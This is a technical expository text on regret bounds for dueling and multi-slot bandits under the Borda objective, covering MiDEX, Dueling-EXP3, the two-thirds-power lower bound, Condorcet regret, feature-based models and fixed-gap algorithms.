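$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i \tilde q_t(i)\,e^{\eta \hat s_t(i)} \le 1 + \eta \sum_i \tilde q_t(i)\,\hat s_t(i) + \eta^2 \sum_i \tilde q_t(i)\,\hat s_t(i)^2,$$

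since $e^x \le 1 + x + x^2$ whenever x is at most 1. Gajane chooses γ large enough that $\eta \hat s_t(i)$ never exceeds 1. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

$$\sum_t \hat s_t(i^*) - \sum_t \sum_i \tilde q_t(i)\,\hat s_t(i) \le \frac{\log K}{\eta} + \eta \sum_t \sum_i \tilde q_t(i)\,\hat s_t(i)^2.$$

The left side is the regret of the weights measured in estimated scores. In expectation the estimates become true scores. Each slot also holds option i with probability $q_t(i)$, so the same calculation covers the regret of all m slots. After allowing for uniform exploration, Gajane obtains

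$$\mathbb{E}[R_T^s] \le \gamma T + \frac{\log K}{\eta} + G^2\,\frac{\eta K T}{\gamma},$$

where $R_T^s$ is regret in shifted scores. The term γT is the cost of showing random options, log K/η is the cost of learning slowly, and the last term is the cost of noise.

Each parameter involves a trade-off. More exploration reduces noise but shows more poor options, while a higher learning rate finds good options sooner but reacts more to chance. Ignoring constants, setting γ = √(ηK) makes the costs of exploration and noise equal, at T√(ηK) each. Making log K/η equal to this as well gives

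$$\eta = \Bigl(\frac{\log K}{T\sqrt K}\Bigr)^{2/3},$$

and each of the three terms is then $(K \log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. With numerical rewards, the noise term would be ηKT. Balancing that against log K/η gives √(KT log K), so the two-thirds power comes from the extra 1/γ. Saha and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, apart from the logarithm, so a better proof could not bring the rate down to a square root.

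Both η and γ depend on the horizon T, so the learner has to know T in advance. If it does not, it can guess a horizon and restart with twice the guess each time it reaches the end, which increases the regret bound by only a constant factor.

### What the bound means in rounds

With the constants included, Gajane's main theorem bounds expected regret by $c\,(K \log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. The constant c depends on m through G = (3m + 1)/(2m + 2), the limit on the corrected outcome:

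$$c = 3.78\,(m')^{2/3}, \qquad m' = \sqrt{\tfrac32} + \sqrt{\tfrac23}\,G^2.$$

He simplifies c to 8.13 for every m. His formula approaches 7.97 as m grows, so 8.13 is slightly larger than necessary.

For particular values of K and m, the bound can be much tighter. The figure 3.78 is twice 1.89, where two is the largest value of K/(K − 1), reached at K = 2. With ten options, K/(K − 1) is only 10/9. For K = 10 and m = 4, m′ is about 2.605 and the constant falls from 8.13 to 3.975. The table gives the resulting bounds on average regret per round.

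| Comparisons | Simplified bound (8.13) | Finer bound (3.975) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Average regret never exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With a constant c, the bound falls below 1 only when T is greater than $c^3 K \log K$, which is about 12,400 comparisons for the simplified bound and 1,450 for the finer one. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.05 takes 8,000 times as many, because halving the bound requires eight times the rounds. This is about 99 million comparisons with the simplified constant and 11.6 million with the finer one.

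The figure of 1,450 understates how many comparisons it takes for the theorem's guarantee to become useful. A learner that always fills its slots at random has an expected average regret of at most 0.5, because the options' Borda scores average one half in every round. The finer bound improves on this only after about 11,600 comparisons.

Some of this comes from a loose step in the proof. Gajane allows γT for regret from exploration, as if a random option might have a score of zero. Since the average shifted score is one half, exploration adds at most γT/2 to the regret. Using this smaller term and choosing η again reduces the number of comparisons needed for any given average regret by about two-fifths, but a target of 0.05 still requires millions of comparisons. The bound also covers the worst possible sequence of preferences, so actual regret may be far lower, but Gajane reports no simulations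 that would show by how much.

### Larger subsets add noise

As m grows, copies of the same option are compared with each other more often, so the correction has to scale the outcome by a larger factor. The table shows the effect on the variance of the corrected outcome when x and y are evenly matched and when x beats y with probability 0.9.

| Slots | Chance that x meets y | Win / loss counts as | Variance, even match | Variance, 0.9 match | Constant for K = 10 |
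|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 3.70 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.25 / −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 3.98 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.4 / −0.4 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 4.22 |

In very large subsets, the chance that x meets y approaches one half, and the variance for an even match approaches 1, four times its value in a duel. The variance grows by a larger factor when one item is clearly preferred. If one item beats the other with probability 0.9, the result of a duel is fairly predictable, but in a large subset nearly half the rounds are decided between two copies of the same item, and the variance rises more than ninefold. Subsets of size three and four are equally noisy because x meets y with probability 2/3 in both.

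The constant in the bound rises more slowly than the variance because it also covers exploration and the proof bounds the outcome by its largest value. The number of rounds grows with the cube of the constant, so the same guarantee requires 24 per cent more comparisons with four slots than with two, and 48 per cent more with ten. The analysis by Saha and colleagues is a little tighter for duels, with a constant of 3K/(K − 1), or 3.33 for ten options. With that constant, the bound on average regret falls to 0.05 after about 6.8 million duels, against 11.6 million comparisons of four slots. If the pairwise-subset model holds and the learner can choose the number of slots, it should use duels.

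The subset size may also change from round to round. MiDEX then uses the current value of m in its correction, and the constant in Gajane's bound is the largest among those for the sizes that occur.

### Two slips in the proof

Gajane's printed proof contains two mistakes, neither of which affects the result.

He claims that $\eta \hat s_t(i)$ always lies between 0 and 1. The upper limit is right, but a corrected outcome of −0.25 gives a negative estimate. The error is harmless because the inequality $e^x \le 1 + x + x^2$ also holds for every negative $x$. The second-moment bound still holds too, since the absolute value of a corrected loss is at most one half.

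The other mistake concerns rounds in which the learner draws the same option twice. The winning slot then always holds x, so MiDEX always records a win for x, while the proof assumes a win has probability 1/2. With four slots, such a round counts as 1.25 when it should count as 0.5 on average. The learner draws option i twice with probability $q_t(i)^2$ and divides by $K\,q_t(i)^2$, so the error adds 0.75/K to every option's expected estimate. This doesn't change the differences between scores, and regret depends only on those differences. In the exploration term, the additions for the Borda winner and for a random option cancel. An implementation can avoid the error by tracking which slots were filled for x and which for y, and recording a win for x only when one of x's slots wins.

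Akash and colleagues, a team that includes Gajane, do without the correction. They use the same copies of two options but feed the winner directly to a dueling algorithm. The algorithm then behaves as if the preference matrix were

$$\hat P_t(i,j) = \frac{1-\beta_m}{2} + \beta_m\,P_t(i,j),$$

in which every preference is closer to one half. They apply this to the Condorcet winner, but the same algebra works for Borda scores, which all shrink towards one half by the factor $\beta_m$. Running Dueling-EXP3 on the uncorrected winners therefore has a regret of at most $1/\beta_m$ times its usual bound, and $1/\beta_m$ is always below two. The rate in Gajane's theorem thus does not depend on his correction. What the correction improves is the constant, which for ten options and four slots is 3.98 with it and 5.0 without.

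### A guarantee for a single run

All these bounds concern expected regret, so an unlucky run could be much worse. A good option might lose its first few rounds, after which the learner would rarely draw it and its estimates would stay at zero for a long time. Saha and colleagues guard against this with a second version of Dueling-EXP3, which adds a bonus of $\lambda/q_t(i)$ to each option's estimate in every round. The constant λ is small, but the bonus is large for options that the learner seldom draws. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an option's total estimate then falls short of its true total by at most log(1/δ)/(γλ). The added error is modest, because the bonuses, weighted by the probability of drawing each option, sum to only Kλ per round.

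The resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It equals their bound on expected regret, with its constant of 6, multiplied by

$$2^{1/3}\left(1 + \frac13\sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{\log K}}\right).$$

For ten options and 99 per cent confidence, this factor is about 2.3.

One step of the proof is incomplete. It replaces a sum of observed outcomes, each divided by the probability of drawing the opponent, with the sum of their conditional means. The two sums have the same expectation but can differ in any particular run, and a high-probability bound has to account for that difference. Freedman's inequality, a standard tool for sums of this kind, fixes the step. Each term has a conditional variance of at most 1/γ, so over T rounds the two sums differ by order √(T/γ), up to a factor that depends on δ. With γ of order $(K \log K/T)^{1/3}$, this is $T^{2/3}/(K \log K)^{1/6}$, which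 is smaller than the main term. The rate therefore still holds, though the exact constant has to be slightly larger.

Gajane leaves a high-probability analysis of MiDEX to future work. For even m, most of that analysis follows from results already described. The uncorrected winner is a valid duel result under the matrix $\hat P_t$, and the average regret of the m slots exactly equals the average regret of x and y, so the high-probability version of Dueling-EXP3 applies with its bound divided by $\beta_m$.

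### If raters follow Plackett-Luce

MiDEX's correction assumes the pairwise-subset model. Suppose that people instead choose according to Plackett-Luce, where each slot wins in proportion to the weight of its option. With m/2 copies of each option, the copies cancel:

$$\frac{\frac m2\,w_x}{\frac m2\,w_x + \frac m2\,w_y} = \frac{w_x}{w_x + w_y} = P(x,y).$$

The winner is already an unbiased duel result and needs no correction. MiDEX corrects it anyway, and the average corrected outcome becomes

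$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\beta_m}\Bigl(P(x,y) - \frac12\Bigr).$$

This multiplies every preference's distance from one half by the same factor, 2 − 2/m for even m. With four slots the factor is 1.5, so a preference of 0.9 becomes 1.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, but MiDEX uses the value only as a score. Because the factor is the same for every pair and round, the order of the Borda totals does not change, so the Borda winner stays the same.

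Regret in stretched scores satisfies the same bound as before, and true regret is $\beta_m$ times that regret, which lowers the bound by a third when there are four slots. Under Plackett-Luce, no rounds are wasted on hidden duels between copies.

With odd m the distortion is less regular, because the option with the extra slot gains more in close contests than in lopsided ones. For three slots, the factor rises from 1.33 near an even match to 1.5 near certainty. Large preferences therefore get slightly too much weight, which can change the estimated Borda winner when preferences vary over time. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.601 in two rounds out of three, B beats A with probability 0.7 in the third, and a very weak option C nearly always loses to both. A is narrowly the true Borda winner, but MiDEX's estimates rank B first. Settling on B would add less than 0.001 to the regret per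 round, so the error matters little here.

Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each copy, causes a similar irregularity for even m as well. With four slots, the factor is then about 1.8 when the two items are almost equally preferred and falls towards 1.5 as preferences become certain.

When it is unclear which model applies, using an even number of slots without the correction is safer. The average outcome is then a linear function of the true preference under both the pairwise-subset and Plackett-Luce models, so the Borda winner is correct under either. The drawback, if the pairwise-subset model holds, is the somewhat larger constant.

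## Why regret must grow as the two-thirds power of time

MiDEX's regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ because its score estimates are so noisy. Saha and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this noise when there are at least three options. Their proof uses a simple family of preference matrices on which every learner does badly, and it shows where the difficulty comes from.

### The hard case

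Half of the K options are good and half are bad. Two options from the same half are evenly matched, and a good option beats a bad one with chance 0.9. One good option is special, because it beats each bad option with chance 0.9 + ε, where ε is small. The learner may know all of this except which good option is the special one. With ten options, the Borda scores are:

| Option | Against the other good options | Against the other bad options | Borda score |
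|---|---|---|---|
| Special | 0.5 | 0.9 + ε | 0.722 + 0.556ε |
| Other good (4) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.722 |
| Bad (5) | 0.1, or 0.1 − ε against the special one | 0.5 | 0.278 − 0.111ε |

The learner has three ways to spend a round:

- A duel between two good options has a regret of at most 0.556ε, but it is an even match whichever option is special, so its result carries no information.
- A duel between two bad options is just as uninformative and has a regret of about 0.44.
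- A duel between a good option and a bad one is informative, because the special option wins slightly more often. Its regret is about 0.22.

The learner therefore incurs about 0.22 regret for every useful observation, however much it has already learned. In an ordinary bandit problem, it would learn about a good option by showing that option and seeing its reward, which would add at most about ε regret.

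### Balancing search against settling

Suppose the learner tests each of the five good options against bad ones until ε is 2.5 times the standard error of the difference between two win rates. This takes about 1.125/ε² duels per option and identifies the special option about 97 times in 100. At 0.22 per duel, the total regret is about 1.25/ε². Alternatively, the learner can skip the search and settle on a good option at random. It then picks the wrong one four times in five, with an expected regret of 0.444ε per round. Over a million rounds, the two plans compare as follows:

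| ε | Regret from searching | Regret from settling at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 22,200 |
| 0.02 | 3,100 | 8,900 |
| 0.014 | 6,400 | 6,200 |
| 0.01 | 12,500 | 4,400 |
| 0.005 | 50,000 | 2,200 |

When ε is large, the search is short and worth doing. When ε is very small, the options are so similar that a wrong choice hardly matters. The worst ε is about 0.014, where both plans have a regret of about 6,300.

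For general K, the search takes on the order of 1/ε² duels for each of K/2 good options, so its regret is of order K/ε². Settling has a regret of order εT. The better plan therefore has a regret of order

$$\min\left(\epsilon T,\ \frac{K}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

which is largest when the two terms are equal, at ε = (K/T)^(1/3). Substituting this value gives $K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. If the horizon becomes eight times as long, the worst ε halves and regret quadruples.

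The same calculation for an ordinary bandit gives regret that grows as the square root of time. The learner still needs about K/ε² observations, but each adds about ε to the regret instead of 0.22, so the search adds about K/ε in total. The smaller of εT and K/ε is largest at ε = √(K/T), where it equals √(KT).

### Covering every possible learner

The table compares only two plans, but a lower bound must hold for every learner. Saha and colleagues cover every learner by bounding how much evidence it can collect. Suppose T is at most K/(1440ε³). If the learner runs more than εT duels that involve a bad option, those duels alone add at least 0.2εT to the regret. Otherwise, the average good option gets at most 2εT/K duels against bad ones.

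Each of these duels adds at most 90ε² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how well the data can distinguish a given option being special from no option being special. Averaged over the good options, the total divergence is at most 180ε³T/K, which is no more than 1/8. With so little evidence, the learner behaves in nearly the same way whichever option is special. Averaged over the possible special options, it chooses the special option for both slots in at most three quarters of the rounds, so its regret is of order εT.

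Regret is already of order K/ε² by round K/(1440ε³). For a larger T, it is at least that large, because no round has negative regret when the matrix is fixed.

The printed proof contains a slip that affects the constant but not the rate. It gives the special option a shifted score of 0.7 + ε, but the correct value is 0.7 + ε/2, because the advantage applies against only half the options. The corrected proof gives a lower bound on regret of about $0.0055\,K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, or roughly 120 for ten options and a million rounds. The upper bound for Dueling-EXP3 in the same case is about 95,000. The two bounds grow at the same rate in K and T, apart from a logarithm, but they are too far apart to give a close estimate of the regret. The table's figure of 6,300 lies between them.

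### Larger subsets

Gajane extends the lower bound to subsets of any size by simulating them with duels, for $K \ge 4$ and $T \ge K$. The hard case shows why a larger subset doesn't help under the pairwise-subset model. Playing three copies of a good option with one bad option, instead of one of each, lowers the regret of a round from 0.22 to 0.11. But half the time the hidden duel is then between two copies of the good option, so the average regret per informative duel is still 0.22. With m slots, g of them holding good options and the rest bad ones, the regret per informative duel is 0.222(m − 1)/g. This is never below 0.222, because at least one slot has to hold a bad option, so g is at most m − 1.

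### The preferences never change

Saha and colleagues prove the lower bound in a setting where preferences can change arbitrarily between rounds, but their proof uses the same preference matrix in every round. Even a learner that knows preferences are fixed therefore cannot guarantee a better rate in T over all matrices, so the two-thirds rate does not come from hostile or inconsistent raters.

The hardest ε shrinks as T grows, so the guarantee has to cover a different worst matrix for each horizon. On any single matrix with a clear Borda winner, ε is fixed, so regret can eventually grow much more slowly than T^(2/3).

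The two-thirds rate comes from combining Borda scores with a regret that counts every option shown. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) shows that if regret counts only the first option in each duel, it can be kept to order √T, ignoring K and logarithms. The learner can then pick the second option at random, so the first wins with a probability equal to its Borda score. This is an ordinary bandit problem with rewards of 0 and 1, for which standard algorithms achieve the √T rate. The same rate holds even if preferences change arbitrarily, because some standard bandit algorithms handle arbitrarily changing rewards.

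This method fails when regret also includes the opponent. In the hard case with ten options, a random opponent adds about 0.11 to the regret each round, or 111,000 over a million rounds.

The practical importance of the two-thirds rate thus depends on whether showing a poor option does harm. It may if people see the options as part of a service they are using, but perhaps not if the comparisons are made only to collect data. Under weak regret, which doesn't count the worse option in a duel, testing a good option against a bad one would add at most 0.556ε to the regret, and this particular case would no longer be hard.

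Wu and colleagues also conclude that, when preferences are fixed, a learner can get close to the best possible rate by exploring for a set time and then committing to one option. In the hard case, the learner needs the poor options to compare the good ones, so the regret from each round of exploration never falls. In ordinary bandits, the learner can drop poor options as it goes, which reduces the regret from further exploration. The same plan is inferior there, because its worst-case regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ when √T is possible.

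### Why Condorcet regret is lower

The square-root rate is also achievable if the learner's target is a Condorcet winner. Akash and colleagues achieve it with MetaDueling, their version of MiDEX's two-option method without the correction, which runs Versatile-DB, a dueling algorithm Saha and Gaillard published in 2022. If the same option is a Condorcet winner in every round, expected Condorcet regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 for duels and 8√(KT) + 2 for any subset size. Akash and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(KT), so the rate is the best possible.

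Versatile-DB treats the two slots as two players, each running its own bandit algorithm and earning a reward of 1 for a win. Let a be the Condorcet winner, and let x and y be the players' choices in round t. If the first player had always chosen a, its expected reward in that round would have been $P_t(a,y_t)$ instead of $P_t(x_t,y_t)$. Its bandit algorithm keeps the total of these differences to order √(KT), and the same applies to the second player. Since $P_t(x_t,y_t) + P_t(y_t,x_t) = 1$, adding the two totals gives

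$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[P_t(a,y_t) + P_t(a,x_t) - 1\bigr],$$

which is exactly twice the Condorcet regret. The players never need an opponent that they would not otherwise choose. Borda scores also depend on opponents that good players soon stop choosing, so the same argument doesn't bound Borda regret.

In the hard case, every good option is a Condorcet winner, since the definition allows ties. A learner that settles on any of them has no further Condorcet regret, but its Borda regret grows by 0.556ε per round unless it has found the special one. The two regrets differ, even though the preferences and feedback are the same, because Borda regret depends on how decisively each good option beats the bad ones.

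### The exception for two options

With only two options, the learner can compare them directly and doesn't need a third. If their Borda scores differ by Δ, each duel between them has a regret of Δ/2, and the learner needs about 1/Δ² duels to tell which is better. Saha and colleagues therefore put the regret at order 1/Δ, which leads to a worst-case rate of √T.

A duel between the two options has the same regret as tossing a coin to choose one and putting it in both slots. A learner that cannot decide between them therefore gets the information from the duel without extra regret.

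Adding one bad option to two good ones can raise the worst-case rate from √T to $T^{2/3}$, because the bad option can determine which of the good ones is the Borda winner. Saha and colleagues note that almost the same proof works for this case, where K = 3.

### When preferences follow an order

The lower bound applies even under strong stochastic transitivity, which makes any Condorcet winner a Borda winner too. In the hard case, the special option does better against bad options but has no advantage over the other good ones. This looks artificial, and some assumptions about preferences rule it out. But suppose the special option beats each of the other good options with probability 0.5 + δ, where δ is tiny, say 1/T. The matrix then satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and the special option is the only Condorcet winner. Duels between good options still provide almost no information,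 so the lower bound still holds. The Borda and Condorcet objectives can therefore have the same winner while their regrets grow at different rates.

What does rule out the hard case is a limit on how margins add up. Write M(i, j) = P(i, j) − ½ for the margin by which i beats j. The stochastic triangle inequality says that if i ranks above j and j above k, then

$$M(i,k) \le M(i,j) + M(j,k).$$

In the hard case, the special option beats a bad option by 0.4 + ε, and another good option beats the same bad option by 0.4. By the inequality, the special option must then beat the other good option by at least ε. The learner could detect this advantage through duels between good options, which add little regret.

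Yue and colleagues assumed both conditions in their original work on dueling bandits. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the best possible regret in that setting is of order (K/Δ) log T, where Δ is the smallest margin between any two options. This is regret against the top option in direct duels, but the two conditions also give a bound on Borda regret. Let a be the top option and i any other, and compare how they do against a third option k:

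- If k ranks below i, the triangle inequality gives P(a, k) − P(i, k) ≤ M(a, i).
- If k ranks between a and i, the difference is M(a, k) + M(k, i), and strong stochastic transitivity limits each term to M(a, i).

The difference is therefore at most 2M(a, i) against every third option, and it equals 2M(a, i) when a and i duel each other. Averaging gives b(a) − b(i) ≤ 2M(a, i), so Borda regret is at most twice Condorcet regret. For duels, MetaDueling's Borda regret is at most 8√(KT) + 2 if the same option ranks first in every round and each round's matrix meets both conditions, even if the order of the other options changes.

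### Fixed utilities

The Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which an option's utility is the logarithm of its strength, meets both conditions. To raise its probability of beating a bad option from 0.9 to 0.9 + ε, the special option needs about 11.1ε more utility. It would then beat each of the other good options with probability of about 0.5 + 2.8ε.

A duel between the special option and another good one would give about 2.8 times as much information as a duel against a bad option. With ten options, the duel between two good options would have a regret of about 1.05ε, or 0.015 at ε = 0.014, compared with 0.22 for a duel against a bad option.

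Wu and colleagues reach the square-root rate for this model in another way. Suppose each option has d known features and its utility is a weighted sum of them, with fixed, unknown weights. An earlier algorithm by Saha keeps the total shortfall in utility to about d√T. A difference in Borda score is at most a quarter of the corresponding difference in utility, so Borda regret is also at most of order d√T. If every option has its own unrelated utility, d equals K and the bound becomes K√T, which is weaker than MetaDueling's √(KT).

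Wu and colleagues doubt that real preferences satisfy transitivity and the triangle inequality, so they focus mostly on a more general model.

### Features of pairs

In the general model, the features describe each pair of options instead of each option. If $\phi_{i,j}$ is the list of d known features for the pair, option i beats option j with chance

$$P(i,j) = \mu(\phi_{i,j} \cdot \theta),$$

where θ is a list of d unknown weights and μ is a fixed increasing function, such as the logistic function. This can represent cycles, and it can also represent the hard case.

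Wu and colleagues construct a version with $2^d$ good options and as many bad ones. Each good option has its own pattern of d plus and minus signs, and the unknown weights form a hidden pattern of the same length. A good option beats a bad one with probability ¾, plus a small amount h for each sign that matches the hidden pattern and minus h for each that doesn't. The Borda winner is the good option whose signs all match. Duels between good options are still even.

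Without learning the pattern, the learner has a regret of order dhT. Each duel between a good and a bad option gives some evidence about all d signs at once, so learning them takes about 1/h² duels, each with a regret that does not shrink with h. The minimum of dhT and 1/h² is largest at h = (dT)^(−1/3), which gives the lower bound that Wu and colleagues prove:

$$\Omega\left(d^{2/3}\,T^{2/3}\right).$$

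This bound again holds with fixed preferences. Features can greatly reduce the regret that comes from having many options, but they do not improve the dependence on $T$. With 20 features, the construction has about two million options, so $K^{1/3}$ is 128, while $d^{2/3}$ is 7.4.

Two algorithms from the same paper nearly match the bound:

- BETC-GLM is for fixed preferences. It chooses pairs whose results are most informative about the weights, estimates the weights, computes every option's Borda score from them and shows the top option for the remaining rounds.
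- BEXP3 adapts Dueling-EXP3 to weights that change from round to round, with μ linear. Its regret is of order $(d \log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$.

In simulations over a million rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than Dueling-EXP3, which cannot use features. One simulation used the hard construction with 128 options, and the other used 100 historical events, with preferences fitted to crowd workers' comparisons. Both simulations generated comparison outcomes from models with the kind of features that the new algorithms exploit, which favours them. The simulated hard construction was also easier than the worst case, because it set h to about 0.042, while the formula above gives a hardest value of around 0.006 for six features and a million rounds.

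### Utilities that change

Saha and colleagues leave open whether a regret of order √(KT) is possible when every round's preferences come from utilities, as in Plackett-Luce, but the utilities change arbitrarily between rounds. The bound based on Condorcet regret doesn't answer this question, because it holds only when the same option ranks first in every round.

If preferences are linear in utility, meaning that i beats j with chance ½ plus half the difference between their utilities, then replacing x with i changes the chance of winning by the same amount against every opponent. Each player's shortfall in Versatile-DB is therefore also its shortfall in shifted Borda score, and the two-player argument gives a Borda regret of order √(KT) even if the leader keeps changing.

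For duels under Bradley-Terry-Luce, the answer is no, because changing utilities can reproduce the hard case. Suppose the special option has a fixed utility, at which it beats bad options 90 per cent of the time. In every round, each other good option's utility is 0.62 above or below that level, depending on its own coin toss. A move up raises its chance of beating a bad option by less than a move down lowers it, so on average it wins only 88.6 per cent of those duels. In duels between good options, including the special one, the moves cancel and each side wins half the time on average.

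The learner sees only wins and losses, so it cannot distinguish these preferences from a fixed matrix with the same averages. That matrix is the hard case with ε = 0.014, and smaller swings produce any smaller ε. Regret averaged over the coin tosses must therefore be at least of order $K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. It follows that at least one sequence of utilities fixed in advance forces this much regret.

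The argument does not carry over to larger subsets under Plackett-Luce. If the learner shows the special option with two other good ones, the special option wins 32.1 per cent of the time instead of a third, so the learner can identify it from comparisons that add little regret. Some other pattern of changing utilities might make it harder to detect. In 2026, Akash and colleagues still list using Plackett-Luce and other structure to reduce Borda regret as an open problem.

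## What is gained when preferences stay fixed or change slowly

If one option's lead does not shrink as the horizon grows, regret can grow much more slowly than $T^{2/3}$. Saha and colleagues prove this for duels in what they call the fixed-gap model, where one option, i*, must lead every other option by at least Δ in average Borda score at every point of the run:

$$\frac1t \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} b_\tau(i^*) \ \ge\ \frac1t \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} b_\tau(j) + \Delta \qquad \text{for every } j \neq i^* \text{ and every } t.$$

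Fixed preferences with a single Borda winner meet this condition, with Δ equal to the winner's gap over the runner-up. The condition applies to running averages, so scores can still vary from round to round. An option that leads by 0.4 for the first 1,000 rounds could trail by 0.4 for the next 600 and still be 0.1 ahead on average. Scores can vary less in early rounds, since the running average in the first round is just that round's score.

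### Borda-Confidence-Bound

The algorithm for this model, Borda-Confidence-Bound, does not need to know Δ. It works as follows:

1. The learner draws two different options, x and y, uniformly at random and holds a duel.
2. If x wins, x gets an estimated score of K for that round. Every other option gets 0, and so does x if it loses.
3. The learner averages each option's estimates over all rounds so far and puts a confidence interval around the average, with half-width $2\sqrt{(K/t)\log(2KT/\delta)}$.
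4. Once the lower end of one option's interval is above the upper end of every other interval, the learner fills both slots with that option for the rest of the run.

Option i is x with probability 1/K and then faces a random opponent, so its estimate is correct on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true running averages in every round. Each estimate is then within one half-width of the truth, and the end of its interval is at most one half-width further away. The intervals of i* and any rival must therefore separate by the time four half-widths fit into Δ. Regret is at most 1 per round before that and zero afterwards, which gives

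$$R_T \le \frac{64K}{\Delta^2} \log\frac{2KT}{\delta}.$$

The horizon now appears only inside a logarithm.

The printed algorithm does not use y's wins. The winner of a random duel is option i with probability $2b_t(i)/K$, so the learner could instead estimate K/2 for the winner and 0 for every other option. This estimate is also correct on average, has about half the variance, and lowers the 64 in the bound to 32.

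This version also works with winner feedback from larger subsets. If the learner shows m different options chosen at random, the hidden duel under the pairwise-subset model is between two random options out of all K. The winner has the same distribution as in a random duel, so the learner doesn't need a correction like the one in MiDEX. Subset size therefore doesn't affect the information in a round or its expected regret.

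### Why dropping options helps so little

Saha and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With at least four options and any Δ below 0.1, every algorithm has expected regret of at least order min(ΔT, K/Δ²) for some preferences. The proof uses the hard case from the previous section, with ε proportional to Δ. In ordinary bandits the corresponding regret is of order K/Δ, so at a gap of 0.1, regret under the Borda objective is about ten times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms.

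Saha and colleagues remark that Borda-Confidence-Bound, unlike most ordinary bandit algorithms, would not benefit from dropping options as soon as they are clearly behind. To estimate a Borda score, the learner has to keep drawing opponents from all K options, and the scores of those options average one half in every round. If the Borda winner scores 0.8, the opponent adds 0.15 to the regret per round on average, no matter how few candidates remain.

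Dropping options can still reduce the number of rounds. Suppose preferences are fixed and the winner has nine rivals, one 0.1 behind it and the other eight 0.4 behind. Once the eight are eliminated, the learner can use its duels to test the two leaders against random opponents. Ignoring logarithms, the number of duels is then proportional to about 250 instead of 1,000. The remark is right about the worst case, where half the options are nearly tied, but not about every preference matrix.

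### The bound over a million duels

With ten options, a million duels and δ = 0.01, the logarithm in the gap bound is about 21.4, which makes the bound 13,707/Δ². The worst-case bound for Dueling-EXP3, $6(K\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, is about 171,000 regardless of the gap.

| Gap | Gap bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,480,000 | 171,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,370,000 | 171,000 |
| 0.2 | 343,000 | 171,000 |
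| 0.28 | 175,000 | 171,000 |
| 0.4 | 86,000 | 171,000 |

At a gap of 0.1, the gap bound is larger than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. It is tighter than the other bound only when the gap exceeds about 0.28. Since scores average one half, a Borda winner with that lead must beat a random opponent at least 75 per cent of the time. At a gap of 0.1, the gap bound's logarithmic growth eventually makes it the tighter one, but only after about 28 million duels.

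The crossover depends on the constants used. The bound of 171,000 is on expected regret, while the gap bound holds with 99% probability. Using the high-probability bound for Dueling-EXP3, about 391,000, lowers the crossover to 0.19. With the finer constant for expected regret, the worst-case bound falls to 95,000 and the crossover rises to 0.38.

Actual regret can be far below either bound. Suppose preferences are fixed, the winner scores 0.59 and the other nine options score 0.49. Two half-widths fit into this gap after about 343,000 rounds, and the intervals separate soon afterwards because the estimates are usually much closer to the truth than the intervals allow. A random duel has a regret of 0.09, so the total regret is roughly 35,000. If the learner knew in advance that preferences were fixed and the gap was 0.1, about 2,600 duels spread evenly over the pairs would identify the winner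 with 99% probability. Borda-Confidence-Bound takes much longer because its intervals must hold for an unknown gap, for varying preferences and in all million rounds.

The learner does badly when two options tie for first place. No option's confidence interval ever rises above all the others, so the learner keeps running random duels, even though either leader would be a fine choice. In the hard case with a tiny ε, this gives a regret of about 222,000 over a million rounds, which is more than the worst-case bound for Dueling-EXP3.

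If preferences are fixed, the learner can limit its search to about $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and then commit to the current leader. If no option stands out by then, the leader is close enough to the best that committing to it also gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. This is the explore-then-commit plan of the previous section, except that the learner stops exploring sooner if one option stands out.

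If preferences can change, today's leader may fall behind later. Borda-Confidence-Bound can miss this change when the gap condition fails, because it never checks again after settling on an option. Akash and colleagues' SA-MiDEX algorithm addresses this by continuing to monitor after it settles.

### Finding the winner

If the comparisons serve only to find the Borda winner, the number of duels matters more than regret. Jamieson and colleagues study this problem for fixed preferences. With random opponents, as in the previous section, ordinary bandit algorithms need a number of duels of order $\sum_i 1/\Delta_i^2$, apart from logarithms, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the winner and option i. Jamieson and colleagues prove that this is nearly the best possible. If an algorithm finds the winner with probability at least 1 − δ on every matrix, its expected number of duels is at least

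$$\frac{1}{90} \log\frac{1}{2\delta} \sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

The theorem applies to matrices with at least four options and all entries between 3/8 and 5/8, for δ up to 0.15. With ten options, gaps of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives only 39 duels, so it is useful for judging how the number of duels grows but not for estimating the number itself.

If the learner knows something about the preference matrix, the Borda gaps alone do not determine how hard the problem is. Jamieson and colleagues compare two matrices in which two strong options each beat all the weak ones about three quarters of the time. The Borda gap between the winner and the runner-up is about ε/(K − 1) in both matrices, but in one the winner's whole advantage is an extra ε against a single weak opponent, while in the other it is ε/(K − 1) against every opponent.

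With K = 80 options, an advantage of ε = 0.2 against a single opponent takes some tens of duels with that opponent to detect. If the same total advantage is spread evenly across the options, it is only 0.0025 against each, which takes on the order of 150,000 duels to detect. A learner that knows the preference matrix but not which option is which needs about K log K duels when the advantage is concentrated and about K² when it is spread out.

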